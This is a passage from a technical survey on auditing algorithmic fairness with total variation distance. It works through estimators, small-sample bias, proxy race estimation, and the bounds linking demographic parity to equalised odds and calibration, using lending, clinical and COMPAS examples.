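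Binning sorts the scores into a few intervals and applies the plug-in estimate to the binned scores. Because binning is a form of post-processing, the gap between binned scores can't exceed the gap between the original ones. How much smaller it is depends on the bins. In the lending example, a single cut at 0.5 preserves the gap of 0.4, while a cut at 0.3 gives 0.3. In the spread-out example, where group 1 scores 0.2 or 0.8 and group 0 scores 0.4 or 0.6, a cut at 0.5 reduces the gap from 1 to 0.

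Using more bins hides less of the gap but increases the upward bias, so a binned estimate from a sample can be too low or too high. The auditor should choose the bins before looking at the data, since searching for the bins with the largest gap adds more upward bias. A lender can avoid the problem by releasing only a few grades instead of exact scores. The gap between the groups' grade distributions is then what matters to anyone who uses the grades, and the confidence interval above applies.

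Kernel density estimation replaces each person's score with a bell curve centred on it and averages the curves within each group. The auditor then measures the area between the two averages. Han and colleagues use this method to estimate ABPC, which is twice the TV gap. The result depends on the bandwidth, which is the width of the bell curves. The estimated gap approaches 1 when the curves are very narrow, because curves from different people hardly overlap, and approaches zero when they are very wide, because both averages flatten out.

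Smoothing both groups with the same bandwidth amounts to adding the same kind of random noise to every score, so in the population it cannot raise the gap. Different bandwidths can also create a gap where none exists. Han and colleagues' published code sets each group's bandwidth separately, by default in proportion to the group's standard deviation and to $n_g^{-1/5}$. If both groups' scores follow the same bell-shaped distribution and the samples contain 10,000 and 100 people, the extra smoothing of the smaller sample alone produces a TV gap of about 0.03. The code also measures the area only between 0 and 1. This omits the parts of the smoothed densities outside that range, which tends to lower the estimate when many scores are close to either end.

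Han and colleagues report that, with data on $N$ people, the mean squared error is of order $N^{-4/5}$ for their density-based measure and $N^{-1}$ for their cumulative measure, which equals the Wasserstein distance. The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error, so reducing it to a tenth takes about 316 times as much data for the density-based measure and 100 times as much for the cumulative one.

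They take the density rate from general theory without stating its conditions, which are usually independent observations, smooth densities with bounded second derivatives, and a bandwidth that shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/5}$. If a predictor gives many people exactly the same score, its scores have no density and the rate does not apply. The cumulative rate does not require smooth densities. In their simulations with synthetic data, the cumulative measure also had the lowest relative error, and mutual information had the highest.

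### Training a classifier to guess the group

Another approach is to train a classifier to predict each person's group from the score. If it predicts group 1 for scores in a set $B$, its true positive rate is $P_1(B)$ and its false positive rate is $P_0(B)$. The difference between these rates is at most the TV gap, by the earlier result on balanced error, which *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) also presents as a link between parity and predictability.

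The auditor must calculate the two rates on people not used in training. If a classifier can answer separately for each of 20 outputs, testing it on its own training data gives exactly the plug-in estimate, including its bias. On held-out people, $B$ is already fixed and both rates are simple proportions, so their difference is an unbiased estimate of $P_1(B)-P_0(B)$. In the lending example, with 250 held-out people per group, a classifier that has found the best set would give 0.4 on average, with a standard error of 0.04. For a fair predictor, the average is zero.

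*Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (Tao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the method to compare real data with synthetic data, and shows that the estimate falls short of the true distance by exactly twice the classifier's excess error, the amount by which its error exceeds the lowest possible. A weak classifier therefore makes a predictor look fairer than it is, which gives a company that audits itself an incentive to choose one. In the spread-out example, a classifier with a single threshold can't find a gap larger than 0.5, while one with two thresholds can find the full gap of 1.

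Unequal group sizes cause a similar failure. In the earlier guessing example, which has a 10% minority, a classifier trained for overall accuracy would answer "group 1" for everyone, so the estimated gap would be zero. The auditor can prevent this by giving the two groups equal total weight in training.

Krimmel, Hartout and colleagues (2025), in *PolyGraph Discrepancy*, apply a closely related method to computer-generated graphs such as molecules. They use half the data for fitting and half for testing, and choose among different descriptions of a graph using only the fitting half. TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables, gave them tighter bounds than logistic regression. An auditor could likewise try several classifiers and keep the best, as long as the comparison doesn't use data from the held-out people.

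For two bell-shaped distributions with equal variance, Tao and colleagues prove that the shortfall shrinks roughly as $n^{-2/3}$, and faster if the distributions are further apart. Small gaps, which interest fairness auditors most, are therefore harder to estimate. The result applies to the classifier's true error. Measuring that error on held-out people adds larger sampling noise, of order $n^{-1/2}$.

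### Small groups

The precision of the estimate depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. With 20 equally likely outputs and samples of 10,000 people from one group and 100 from the other, the expected plug-in estimate is 0.17 for a predictor whose true gap is zero. Unlimited data on the larger group would barely change that figure.

Ferrara warns that auditors who compare a single estimate with a fixed limit raise false alarms about small groups, especially those defined by several attributes at once, and miss real disparities in large ones. The thesis proposes hypothesis tests that adapt to group size, with Wald tests, which divide the difference by its standard error, for large groups and Bayesian inference for small ones. The method also identifies a "no-power zone", where there are too few data to detect a disparity of a given size. For example, suppose half of a very large group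 is accepted and an auditor has data on 30 members of another group. A Wald test at the 5% level would not detect a difference in acceptance rates below about 0.18, so failing to find a disparity would be weak evidence that none exists.

The number of people required also depends on the acceptance rates being compared, not just the gap between them. *Total Variation Distance Between Product Distributions* (Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2026) gives the best possible chance of telling which of two known distributions produced $n$ independent observations as $(1+T_n)/2$, where $T_n$ is the TV distance between the distributions of whole samples. With 100 people, an auditor could tell an acceptance rate of 0 from one of 1% with 82% success, because a single acceptance rules out a rate of 0. To tell 50% from 51% with the same success, the auditor would need about 8,000 people, although the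 gap is again 0.01.

*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* studies how much of this work an auditor can leave to a model's owner without trusting them. Checking a claimed rate to within a margin $g$ requires evaluating the model on about $1/g^2$ people. The owner can run these evaluations while the auditor checks only about $1/g$ results. With data from a real population, however, the auditor must still independently sample about $1/g^2$ people, and more if the group is rare and the auditor can't sample from it directly.

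### When group membership is unknown

US law restricts when lenders can ask applicants about race, with mortgages as the main exception. Analysts therefore often use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname and address with census data to give a probability for each race. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) examines how to use these probabilities.

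Suppose half of the applicants have an 80% probability of belonging to group 1 and the other half have a 20% probability. The true acceptance rates are 0.7 in group 1 and 0.3 in group 0, so the lender accepts 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of the first half and 38% of the second. Thresholding assigns each applicant to the more likely group. Weighting counts each applicant partly in both groups, in proportion to the probabilities. Regression fits a straight line to acceptance against the probability of belonging to group 1, and uses the line's values at 1 and 0 as estimates of the acceptance rates in groups 1 and 0.

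| Method | Estimated rate, group 1 | Estimated rate, group 0 | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholding | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Weighting | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Regression | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

More data would not correct the errors of thresholding and weighting, because both mix the two groups. Fisher and colleagues prove that regression converges to the true rates under two main assumptions. The probabilities must be accurate for the people who apply, and among people of the same race, acceptance must be unrelated to surname and address. The second assumption fails if the lender favours certain neighbourhoods. In their simulations, a neighbourhood effect of about 30 percentage points made regression less accurate than the simpler methods. Using surnames alone avoids the dependence on address but gives noisier estimates.

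They tested the methods on 54,248 mortgage applications from the Los Angeles area in 2023 that record the applicants' race. The approval rate for Black applicants was 86.9% of the rate for white applicants. Estimates of this ratio had a root mean square error of 10.6 percentage points using weighting with standard census figures, and 2.2 points using regression with figures adjusted for applicants' incomes. Part of the improvement came from the income adjustment. The simpler methods all made lending look closer to parity than it was. The data lacked surnames, so the researchers drew them at random according to race. This made surnames unrelated to approval among applicants of the same race, which may not be true of real surnames.

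The same idea extends to whole score distributions if scores are also unrelated to surname and address within each group. In the example, the two halves of the applicants differ by 0.6 in their share of group 1, so the TV distance between their score distributions is 0.6 times the TV gap. An auditor can therefore estimate the gap by estimating that distance and dividing it by 0.6. The division also magnifies the bias. With 20 equally likely outputs and 500 people in each half, it raises the expected estimate for a fair predictor from 0.11 to 0.18.

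### Distance to the nearest predictor with parity

Auditing research often starts instead from the distance between a model's behaviour and the nearest behaviour that satisfies a criterion. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* measures this as the TV distance between joint distributions of output and group.

The relation to the TV gap is simple if the groups' sizes are fixed. Let group 1 make up a share $w$ of the population, and let $Q$ be the common distribution that both groups would have under parity. The distance to that distribution is $w\,\mathrm{TV}(P_1,Q)+(1-w)\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0,Q)$. The two TV distances add up to at least the TV gap, so it is cheapest to leave the larger group alone and change only the smaller one:

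$$\min_Q\big[w\,\mathrm{TV}(P_1,Q)+(1-w)\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0,Q)\big]=\min(w,1-w)\,\mathrm{TV}(P_1,P_0).$$

This is why the same rate gap of 0.4 corresponded earlier to 20% of decisions with groups of equal size and 4% with a 10% minority. The paper's general definition also lets the nearest distribution have different group sizes, which a lender cannot change by altering its decisions. Allowing different sizes lowers the distance for equal groups from 0.20 to about 0.18.

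The distance to parity measures the fraction of outputs that would have to change to reach parity, while the TV gap measures how differently the predictor treats the groups. If a minority makes up 1% of the population, the distance cannot exceed 0.01, even if the predictor accepts everyone in the majority and no one in the minority.

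## Equalised odds limits the gap to the difference in base rates

A TV gap of 0.4 can arise in two ways. The lender may give one group higher scores than the other among both good payers and bad payers, or one group may contain more good payers. Telling these apart requires the true label $Y$.

### Splitting the gap by true label

Equalised odds compares people with the same label, so two TV distances measure how far a predictor falls short of it, one among good payers and one among bad payers:

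$$\varepsilon_1=\mathrm{TV}(P_{1,1},P_{0,1}),\qquad \varepsilon_0=\mathrm{TV}(P_{1,0},P_{0,0}).$$

In the lending example, 40% of group 1 score 0.8, and 80% of those applicants repay. Applicants who repay make up 60% of the group, so the share of them who score 0.8 is 0.4 × 0.8 / 0.6 = 16/30. The other entries in the table come from the same calculation.

| Score | Good payers, group 1 | Good payers, group 0 | Bad payers, group 1 | Bad payers, group 0 |
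|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1/30 | 6/30 | 6/30 | 16/30 |
| 0.4 | 4/30 | 9/30 | 9/30 | 9/30 |
| 0.6 | 9/30 | 9/30 | 9/30 | 4/30 |
| 0.8 | 16/30 | 6/30 | 6/30 | 1/30 |

Both $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_0$ are 1/3. The two middle columns are identical, so good payers in group 0 get the same scores as bad payers in group 1. With a threshold of 0.6, the lender accepts 83% of good payers in group 1 and 50% in group 0. It accepts 50% of bad payers in group 1 and 17% in group 0.

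To relate these figures to the overall gap, write each group's distribution as a mixture of its good and bad payers:

$$P_g=p_g\,P_{g,1}+(1-p_g)\,P_{g,0}.$$

Subtracting one group's mixture from the other's and rearranging gives

$$\begin{aligned}P_1-P_0={}&p_0\,(P_{1,1}-P_{0,1})+(1-p_0)\,(P_{1,0}-P_{0,0})\\&+(p_1-p_0)\,(P_{1,1}-P_{1,0}).\end{aligned}$$

The first two terms compare people with the same label across groups. The third compares good and bad payers within group 1, and it matters only if the base rates differ. Let $\tau=\mathrm{TV}(P_{1,1},P_{1,0})$, which measures how well the score separates good payers from bad ones in that group. Since the absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values,

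$$\mathrm{TV}(P_1,P_0)\le p_0\,\varepsilon_1+(1-p_0)\,\varepsilon_0+|p_1-p_0|\,\tau .$$

In the lending example $\tau$ is also 1/3, and the right-hand side is 0.4/3 + 0.6/3 + 0.2/3 = 0.4, which equals the TV gap. The bound is tight because the three terms don't have opposite signs at any score, so nothing cancels. Base rates account directly for only 0.067 of the gap, or one sixth, even though the score is calibrated in both groups.

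This split divides up the gap but does not identify its causes. It would be equally valid to weight the first two terms by group 1's base rate and take $\tau$ from group 0. In the example, this would raise the contribution of good payers from 0.13 to 0.2, lower that of bad payers from 0.2 to 0.13, and leave the base-rate term unchanged.

### The ceiling

Under exact equalised odds, the first two terms vanish and

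$$\mathrm{TV}(P_1,P_0)=|p_1-p_0|\,\tau\le|p_1-p_0| .$$

Suppose the lender accepted 80% of good payers and 30% of bad payers in both groups. For yes-or-no decisions $\tau$ is the difference between these two rates, here 0.5, so the gap would be 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. This matches the acceptance rates, which would be 60% in group 1 and 50% in group 0. A lender that predicted repayment perfectly would have $\tau=1$ and the maximum gap of 0.2, while less accurate predictors would have smaller gaps.

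Yeom and Tschantz proved this limit for categorical outputs and for labels with any number of categories. Under equalised odds, the groups' outputs are distributed as if the same random rule had turned each group's labels into outputs. By the earlier result on post-processing, the gap between the groups' outputs therefore cannot exceed the gap between their labels. For a yes-or-no label, the gap between labels is the difference in base rates.

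The theorem is about whether applicants would actually repay, so it assumes that the recorded labels are accurate. Suppose 60% of each group would repay, but faulty records show 60% for one group and 40% for the other. A predictor that reproduced the records perfectly would satisfy equalised odds on those records and still have a gap of 0.2, although the groups would repay at the same rate. Yeom and Tschantz call this disparity amplification.

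Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, reach the same ceiling for yes-or-no classifiers. They start from representations, the lists of numbers that a neural network computes from people's records before it makes a decision. Their theorem assumes that, among people with the same label, these representations have exactly the same distribution in both groups. Any classifier that uses only the representations then satisfies equalised odds. The proof first limits the difference in acceptance rates to

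$$|p_1-p_0|\,(\text{true positive rate}+\text{false positive rate}),$$

then does the same for refusals and combines the two. For the lender with rates of 80% and 30%, this gives a limit of 0.2, twice the actual gap, because the exact formula contains the difference between the two rates and not their sum.

Zhao and colleagues describe their method as preserving the demographic parity gap "for free", but they are comparing the classifier's gap with the gap in the labels, not with the previous predictor's gap. If base rates differ, a lender that already accepts equal shares of both groups would create a gap by switching to a useful predictor with equalised odds.

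### When both criteria can hold

Exact parity and exact equalised odds together require $|p_1-p_0|\,\tau=0$. So either the base rates are equal or the score has the same distribution among good and bad payers, in which case it gives no information about who will repay. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* proves this for yes-or-no labels and decisions, assuming that the labels are sound.

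The paper also gives a geometric explanation. If a lender accepts a share $q$ of a group with base rate $p$, its error rates in that group must satisfy

$$p\cdot\text{true positive rate}+(1-p)\cdot\text{false positive rate}=q .$$

On a graph of one rate against the other, this is a straight line whose slope depends on $p$. Two groups with the same acceptance rate $q$ but different base rates have different lines, which cross only where both rates equal $q$. At that point the lender accepts good and bad payers with the same probability.

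The authors, Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, conclude that an organisation with unequal base rates must select people at random if it has to satisfy both criteria. That is correct for exact equality, but few organisations need exact equality. Rearranging the decomposition shows how much room a tolerance leaves:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_1,P_0)+p_0\,\varepsilon_1+(1-p_0)\,\varepsilon_0\ge|p_1-p_0|\,\tau .$$

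With base rates of 0.6 and 0.4 and $\tau=0.5$, the TV gap and the weighted average of the two error gaps must add up to at least 0.1. If the lender keeps the TV gap to 0.02, the weighted average of the error gaps is at least 0.08. With base rates of 0.52 and 0.48, the sum could be as low as 0.02, so a useful score could come close to meeting both demographic parity and equalised odds.

### Equal acceptance rates with unequal errors

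Parity does not limit $\varepsilon_1$ or $\varepsilon_0$. Good payers make up 40% of group 0, and bad payers make up 40% of group 1. If the lender accepted exactly these applicants, the two groups would have equal acceptance rates, but $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_0$ would both be 1.

*Unravelling the (In)compatibility* gives a less extreme example. A bank screens mortgage applications from 6,000 experienced workers, of whom 2,000 would repay on time, and 2,000 young workers, of whom 200 would repay on time. The table compares four ways of selecting applicants, with the figure for experienced workers first in each cell.

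| Selection | Acceptance rate | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% |
| Equalised odds | 43% / 34% | 70% / 70% | 30% / 30% |
| Parity with equal true positive rates | 30% / 30% | 70% / 70% | 10% / 26% |
| Parity with equal false positive rates | 35% / 35% | 45% / 80% | 30% / 30% |

In the third row, the bank accepts 1,800 experienced workers, of whom 400 would not repay, and 600 young workers, of whom 460 would not. The acceptance rates are equal because, in the decomposition, the young workers' higher false positive rate adds about 10 percentage points to their acceptance rate and their lower base rate subtracts the same amount. In the fourth row, among workers who would repay, the chance of acceptance is 80% for young workers and 45% for experienced workers.

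Someone who saw only the acceptance rates could not distinguish these two rows from a bank with equal error rates. A gap in acceptance rates also does not imply that error rates differ, as the second row shows. This matters because many audits have no reliable labels. Bargh and colleagues note that guidance on risk profiling from the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights recommends checking parity but does not explicitly mention error rates. They ask auditors to investigate base rates before relying on parity alone, which is sensible even if auditors can only estimate those rates roughly.

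### When an accurate predictor satisfies equalised odds

A perfect predictor always satisfies equalised odds, but real predictors work from incomplete records. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) uses causal diagrams to determine when the best possible predictor will satisfy it. Of the six kinds of difference between groups that the paper compares, only label shift guarantees this, and only if the predictor does not use group membership. Under label shift, good payers have the same kinds of records in both groups, and so do bad payers, but the proportion of good payers differs.

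Suppose that in each group 80% of good payers and 30% of bad payers have a clean credit record. The groups are of equal size, with base rates of 0.6 in group 1 and 0.4 in group 0. The best score that ignores group is then 0.73 for a clean record and 0.22 otherwise. It satisfies equalised odds and has a TV gap of 0.1. If the score also uses group, it is 0.80 for a clean record and 0.30 otherwise in group 1, and 0.64 and 0.16 in group 0. No score value now occurs in both groups, so the TV gap and both error gaps are 1. A threshold of 0.5 still accepts the same people under either score, namely those with a clean record.

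Xu proves that, under label shift and given some overlap between groups and labels, a predictor that satisfies equalised odds exactly can carry no more information about the label than the best predictor that ignores group. Xu measures violations of equalised odds by conditional mutual information, which is how much the output reveals about group once the label is known. It is zero exactly when $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_0$ are both zero, and about 0.12 bits in the lending example.

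The lending example is closer to covariate shift, where the same record implies the same chance of repayment in both groups but the groups' records differ. The best predictor then generally violates equalised odds. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that equal performance across groups is an unreliable measure of fairness when the data accurately reflect real disparities. They recommend that evaluators state their causal assumptions and test whether outcomes for people with similar records differ between groups.

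### Parity among people with the same income

Equalised odds requires demographic parity among people with the same label. Conditional demographic parity replaces the label with another characteristic, such as income, and requires parity at each level of it. Researchers usually call this characteristic the legitimate feature.

Ghassemi, Mishler and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport*, illustrate the difference from ordinary parity with a hypothetical lender.

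| Income | Approval rate, men | Approval rate, women | Share of male applicants | Share of female applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| Medium | 60% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Low | 40% | 20% | 60% | 10% |
| Overall | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The overall rates are equal, but the rate for women is 20 percentage points lower at every income level. If applicants with the same income are equally qualified, the lender appears to discriminate against women, whose higher incomes offset the gap in the overall rates.

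The earlier decomposition carries over. Let $r_g(\ell)$ be the share of group $g$ at income level $\ell$, and let $P_g^{\ell}$ be the distribution of outputs among those people. Then

$$P_1-P_0=\sum_\ell r_0(\ell)\,\big(P_1^{\ell}-P_0^{\ell}\big)+\sum_\ell\big(r_1(\ell)-r_0(\ell)\big)\,P_1^{\ell}.$$

With men as group 1, the first sum adds 20 points to men's approval rate relative to women's, and the second subtracts 20 points because men have lower incomes. If the lender applied the men's approval rates to everyone, conditional parity would hold and the first sum would be zero, but the lender would approve 50% of men and 70% of women.

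Under exact conditional parity, the TV gap is at most the TV distance between the groups' distributions of the legitimate feature. For the incomes in the table, that distance is 0.5. The bound under equalised odds is the special case in which the feature is the true label. The two cases differ in practice because a lender knows an applicant's income when it decides, but learns whether the applicant repays only later, and only if it grants the loan.

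*Who Should Be Generated?* (2026) stresses that the choice of legitimate features has to be justified from outside the mathematics, such as by law or knowledge of the field, and that the chosen features can themselves encode past unfairness. The choice can decide whether a predictor passes. If no feature counts as legitimate, the criterion is ordinary demographic parity. If the whole record counts as legitimate, every predictor that uses only the record passes, however large its TV gap.

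Insurance researchers have proposed safeguards. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) accepts a feature only if it captures real differences in expected losses consistently across groups and is not a proxy for the protected attribute. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) fixes the list of legitimate rating factors before the test, so that an insurer cannot search for a list that makes the disparity disappear. To define parity, the first paper compares only average premiums at each level of the legitimate features, while the second requires the whole distribution of prices to match.

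Combining the gaps at different levels into one figure also requires choosing how to weight them. If men and women in the table had equal approval rates at every income level except high, where the rates differed by 20 points, the average gap would be 2 points weighted by men's income distribution and 12 points weighted by women's. Ghassemi and colleagues leave these weights to the user and measure the difference at each level by the Wasserstein distance.

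Splitting the data also leaves smaller samples, in which chance inflates the estimated gap more. Suppose a lender approves half of all applicants regardless of group or income. With 500 men and 500 women, the expected estimate of the gap is about 0.025. It rises to about 0.11 if the auditor divides them evenly among 20 income levels and averages the gaps.

### Evidence from clinical models

Hospitals use similar models to predict which patients will die, stay a long time or return soon after discharge. In *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (2020), Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah tested the effects of training such models to satisfy fairness criteria. They used records of 198,644 patients from Stanford's hospitals, about 8 million from an insurance database and 26,170 from intensive care in Boston. For each of 25 combinations of database, outcome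 and sensitive attribute (race and ethnicity, sex or age), they trained neural networks with increasingly strong penalties for violating parity, equalised odds or equal opportunity. Equal opportunity is weaker than equalised odds because it requires the same predictions across groups only among people with a positive label.

In the Stanford data, 24.4% of men and 16.6% of women stayed for seven days or more, so a model with exact equalised odds could have a TV gap of at most 0.078 between the sexes. For death in hospital, the rates were 2.7% and 1.6%, so the gap could be at most 0.011. Equalised odds would therefore nearly imply parity for this outcome, at least when parity is measured by differences.

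Equal opportunity alone does not guarantee this limit. It sets $\varepsilon_1$ to zero, but when the outcome is death in hospital, that term has only about 2% of the weight in the decomposition, and the gap among survivors has the other 98%. This may help explain why, in the study, penalising differences among patients who died moved the Stanford models further from parity for all three attributes.

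The conflict did not appear in a model predicting readmission within 30 days, with age as the attribute. The strongest penalty of this type reduced the researchers' measure of the departure from parity (based on the Wasserstein distance) from 0.041 to 0.001, but the model also became much worse at identifying patients who would return, in every age group. The decomposition is consistent with this result if the penalty had made everyone's predictions more alike, because such a change reduces both $\tau$ and the error gaps. A score that carries no information satisfies both criteria.

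Strengthening the penalties for equalised odds and equal opportunity reduced performance within almost every group. Parity penalties had more varied effects, and one raised the readmission model's AUROC for Black patients from 0.66 to 0.69. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not. The researchers acknowledged that penalties may exaggerate the trade-offs compared with training under explicit constraints.

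According to *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Pfohl and colleagues found in a 2022 follow-up that adding fairness terms to training typically improved neither performance nor net benefit, and recommended adjusting decision thresholds after training.

However, the losses are not inevitable. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* reports that correcting models for calibration or false negative rates left the average AUROC within 0.01 of the original in both of its datasets. In one dataset, balancing false negative rates reduced a measure of precision from 0.67 to 0.64. The 2020 study's targets were broader because they involved matching whole distributions of predictions, so the two sets of results do not necessarily conflict.

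There is still no standard fairness measure for clinical use. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) found 63 fairness metrics in 42 publications. Only 15 of them, including demographic parity, do not depend on the true outcome. The review considers conditional parity especially relevant when factors such as other illnesses justify different risk estimates, and finds that it fits EU non-discrimination law. But it notes that researchers apply the criterion inconsistently when it involves several categories at once. *KAISEN* (2026), an auditing tool for clinical models, reports parity, equalised odds and calibration side by side, and each hospital decides which violations are unacceptable.

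## Calibration sets a lower limit on the gap

Calibration within groups keeps the TV gap at or above the difference in base rates, whereas equalised odds keeps it at or below that difference. Together, these limits imply the best-known impossibility result in algorithmic fairness.

### The floor

If a score is calibrated, a share $s$ of the people in each group who receive score $s$ have a positive label. Adding these people up over all scores gives the group's base rate:

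$$p_g=\sum_s \Pr(Y=1\mid S=s,G=g)\,P_g(s)=\sum_s s\,P_g(s)=\mathbb{E}[S\mid G=g].$$

The mean gap of a calibrated score is therefore exactly the difference in base rates. Since the mean gap never exceeds the TV gap,

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_1,P_0)\ge|p_1-p_0| .$$

In the lending example, the average scores are 0.6 and 0.4, the same as the base rates, and the TV gap of 0.4 is above the lower limit of 0.2. Exact parity requires a gap of zero, so a calibrated score can achieve it only if the base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues pointed out this conflict in 2016.

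The lower limit also holds for grades that satisfy sufficiency. Replacing each grade with its repayment rate gives a calibrated score. This is post-processing, which cannot increase the TV gap, so the grades' gap is at least as large as the calibrated score's.

Only an unusual score reaches the floor. The two groups' distributions would have to differ only at the scores 0 and 1, as they do for a perfect predictor. If all scores lie between $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$, the difference in averages is at most $s_{\max}-s_{\min}$ times the TV gap, which gives a higher floor:

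$$\mathrm{TV}(P_1,P_0)\ge\frac{|p_1-p_0|}{s_{\max}-s_{\min}} .$$

The lender's scores run from 0.2 to 0.8, so its gap must be at least 0.2/0.6, or 0.33. Calibrated scores that stay close to the middle of the scale therefore have a larger minimum gap. Under equalised odds, by contrast, less informative predictors have smaller gaps.

Real scores are only roughly calibrated. If the repayment rate at every score in each group is within $\eta$ of that score, each group's average score is within $\eta$ of its base rate, and the TV gap is at least $|p_1-p_0|-2\eta$.

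### A calibrated score can separate the groups completely

Even with a calibrated score, the groups' scores can barely differ but never overlap, as in the earlier case. Suppose everyone in group 1 scores 0.51 and everyone in group 0 scores 0.49, and 51% of group 1 and 49% of group 0 repay. The score is calibrated, yet a lender using a threshold of 0.5 accepts all of group 1 and refuses all of group 0. The TV gap is 1, while the difference in base rates, the mean gap and the Wasserstein distance are all 0.02.

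Yeom and Tschantz prove that calibration makes the difference in average scores equal to the difference in base rates, provided the recorded labels are accurate. They object that post-processing can turn a small difference in averages into a large difference in decisions. In their example, half of each group repays, so the base rates are equal. Everyone in group 0 scores 0.5. In group 1, the predictor identifies a few bad payers with certainty, say 2% of the group, and scores them 0. Of the remaining 98%, about 51% repay, so they all score 0.51.

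Both groups have calibrated scores that average 0.5, but a threshold between 0.50 and 0.51 accepts 98% of group 1 and no one in group 0. Slightly better records for one group can cause this, so calibration sets no useful upper limit on the TV gap, even when the groups repay at the same rate.

### Predictive parity

For yes-or-no decisions, the relation between base rates and the gap is exact. Let $r_A$ be the repayment rate among accepted applicants and $r_R$ the rate among refused applicants, had they received loans. Predictive parity requires both rates to be the same in the two groups. If the lender accepts a share $a_g$ of group $g$, then $p_g=a_g r_A+(1-a_g)r_R$, and subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

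$$|a_1-a_0|=\frac{|p_1-p_0|}{|r_A-r_R|}$$

as long as the two repayment rates differ. The rate gap is thus never below the difference in base rates, and it grows as the decisions become less informative. With base rates of 0.6 and 0.4, a lender could accept 99% of group 1 and 1% of group 0 and still satisfy predictive parity. In each group, 60.2% of accepted applicants and 39.8% of refused applicants would repay.

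Yeom and Tschantz prove that predictive parity allows a TV gap arbitrarily close to 1, whatever the base rates. Their example is a predictor that almost always outputs the person's group and occasionally outputs the other one. They conclude that predictive parity is an unsuitable safeguard against discrimination that shows up as a difference in outputs.

Benger and Ligett developed a method that takes scores calibrated within groups and makes the most accurate decisions that satisfy both equalities. If the scores are off by at most $\eta$, each of the two repayment rates differs between the groups by at most $2\eta$. In their experiments, the differences were considerably smaller. However, a lender that uses the method accepts a rate gap at least as large as the difference in base rates.

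The lower limit disappears if predictive parity applies only to accepted applicants, as some authors define it. The lender could accept 30% of each group, with 80% of the accepted applicants repaying in both. It would then accept 40% of the good payers in group 1 and 60% of those in group 0.

### Why calibration and equalised odds conflict

Under exact equalised odds, the TV gap equals $|p_1-p_0|\,\tau$, where $\tau$ is the TV distance between the scores of good and bad payers in group 1. Calibration requires the gap to be at least $|p_1-p_0|$. If the base rates differ, equalised odds and calibration can both hold only if $\tau=1$, which means that no good payer shares a score with a bad payer. A calibrated score must then be 1 for everyone who repays and 0 for everyone who doesn't, so it predicts repayment perfectly.

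The same argument works when equalised odds holds only approximately. The decomposition from the previous section limits the TV gap to a weighted average of $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_0$, the two equalised-odds gaps, plus $|p_1-p_0|\,\tau$. The weighted average cannot exceed the larger of the two, so for a calibrated score

$$\max(\varepsilon_1,\varepsilon_0)\ge|p_1-p_0|\,(1-\tau).$$

In the lending example, the lower bound is 0.2 × 2/3, or 0.133, while both gaps are 1/3. Using the higher floor for scores between 0.2 and 0.8 raises the bound to 0.267.

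Kleinberg and colleagues proved a stronger version of the impossibility, which uses only average scores. In addition to calibration, they require good payers to have the same average score in both groups (balance for the positive class) and bad payers to have the same average score in both groups (balance for the negative class). Call these averages $y$ and $x$. Since a calibrated score averages to the base rate,

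$$p_g=p_g\,y+(1-p_g)\,x$$

must hold for both groups. If $p_1\neq p_0$, the only solution is $y=1$ and $x=0$, which is perfect prediction. The lender fails both balance conditions. Good payers average 0.67 in group 1 and 0.5 in group 0, and bad payers average 0.5 and 0.33.

They illustrate the theorem with a genetic test. Suppose more women than men carry a certain disease, and a test estimates each person's probability of being a carrier. Unless the test is perfect, its estimates will be systematically too high or too low for one sex, or the average estimate will differ between healthy women and healthy men, or between female and male carriers. This follows from the arithmetic of risk estimates, regardless of the biology of the disease.

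If base rates are equal, giving everyone the base rate as their score satisfies all three conditions. But a useful score that satisfies them may not exist. Kleinberg and colleagues show that when everyone with the same record must receive the same score, deciding whether a useful one exists is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known.

According to *The Pokémon Theorem*, researchers in the 1960s and 1970s proposed several definitions of fairness for educational and employment tests and showed that they could not all hold at once. The paper shows that when base rates differ, an informative but imperfect score can satisfy at most one of independence, separation and sufficiency.

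### COMPAS

COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants, revived the debate in 2016. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica matched scores from Broward County, Florida, to later arrest records and counted scores of 5 or more out of 10 as higher risk. The table is calculated from ProPublica's published counts, with a new arrest within two years as the positive label.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
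|---|---|---|
| Number of defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Rated higher risk | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| Rated higher risk, among those not rearrested | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| Rated low risk, among those rearrested | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Rearrested, among those rated higher risk | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| Rearrested, among those rated low risk | 35.0% | 28.8% |

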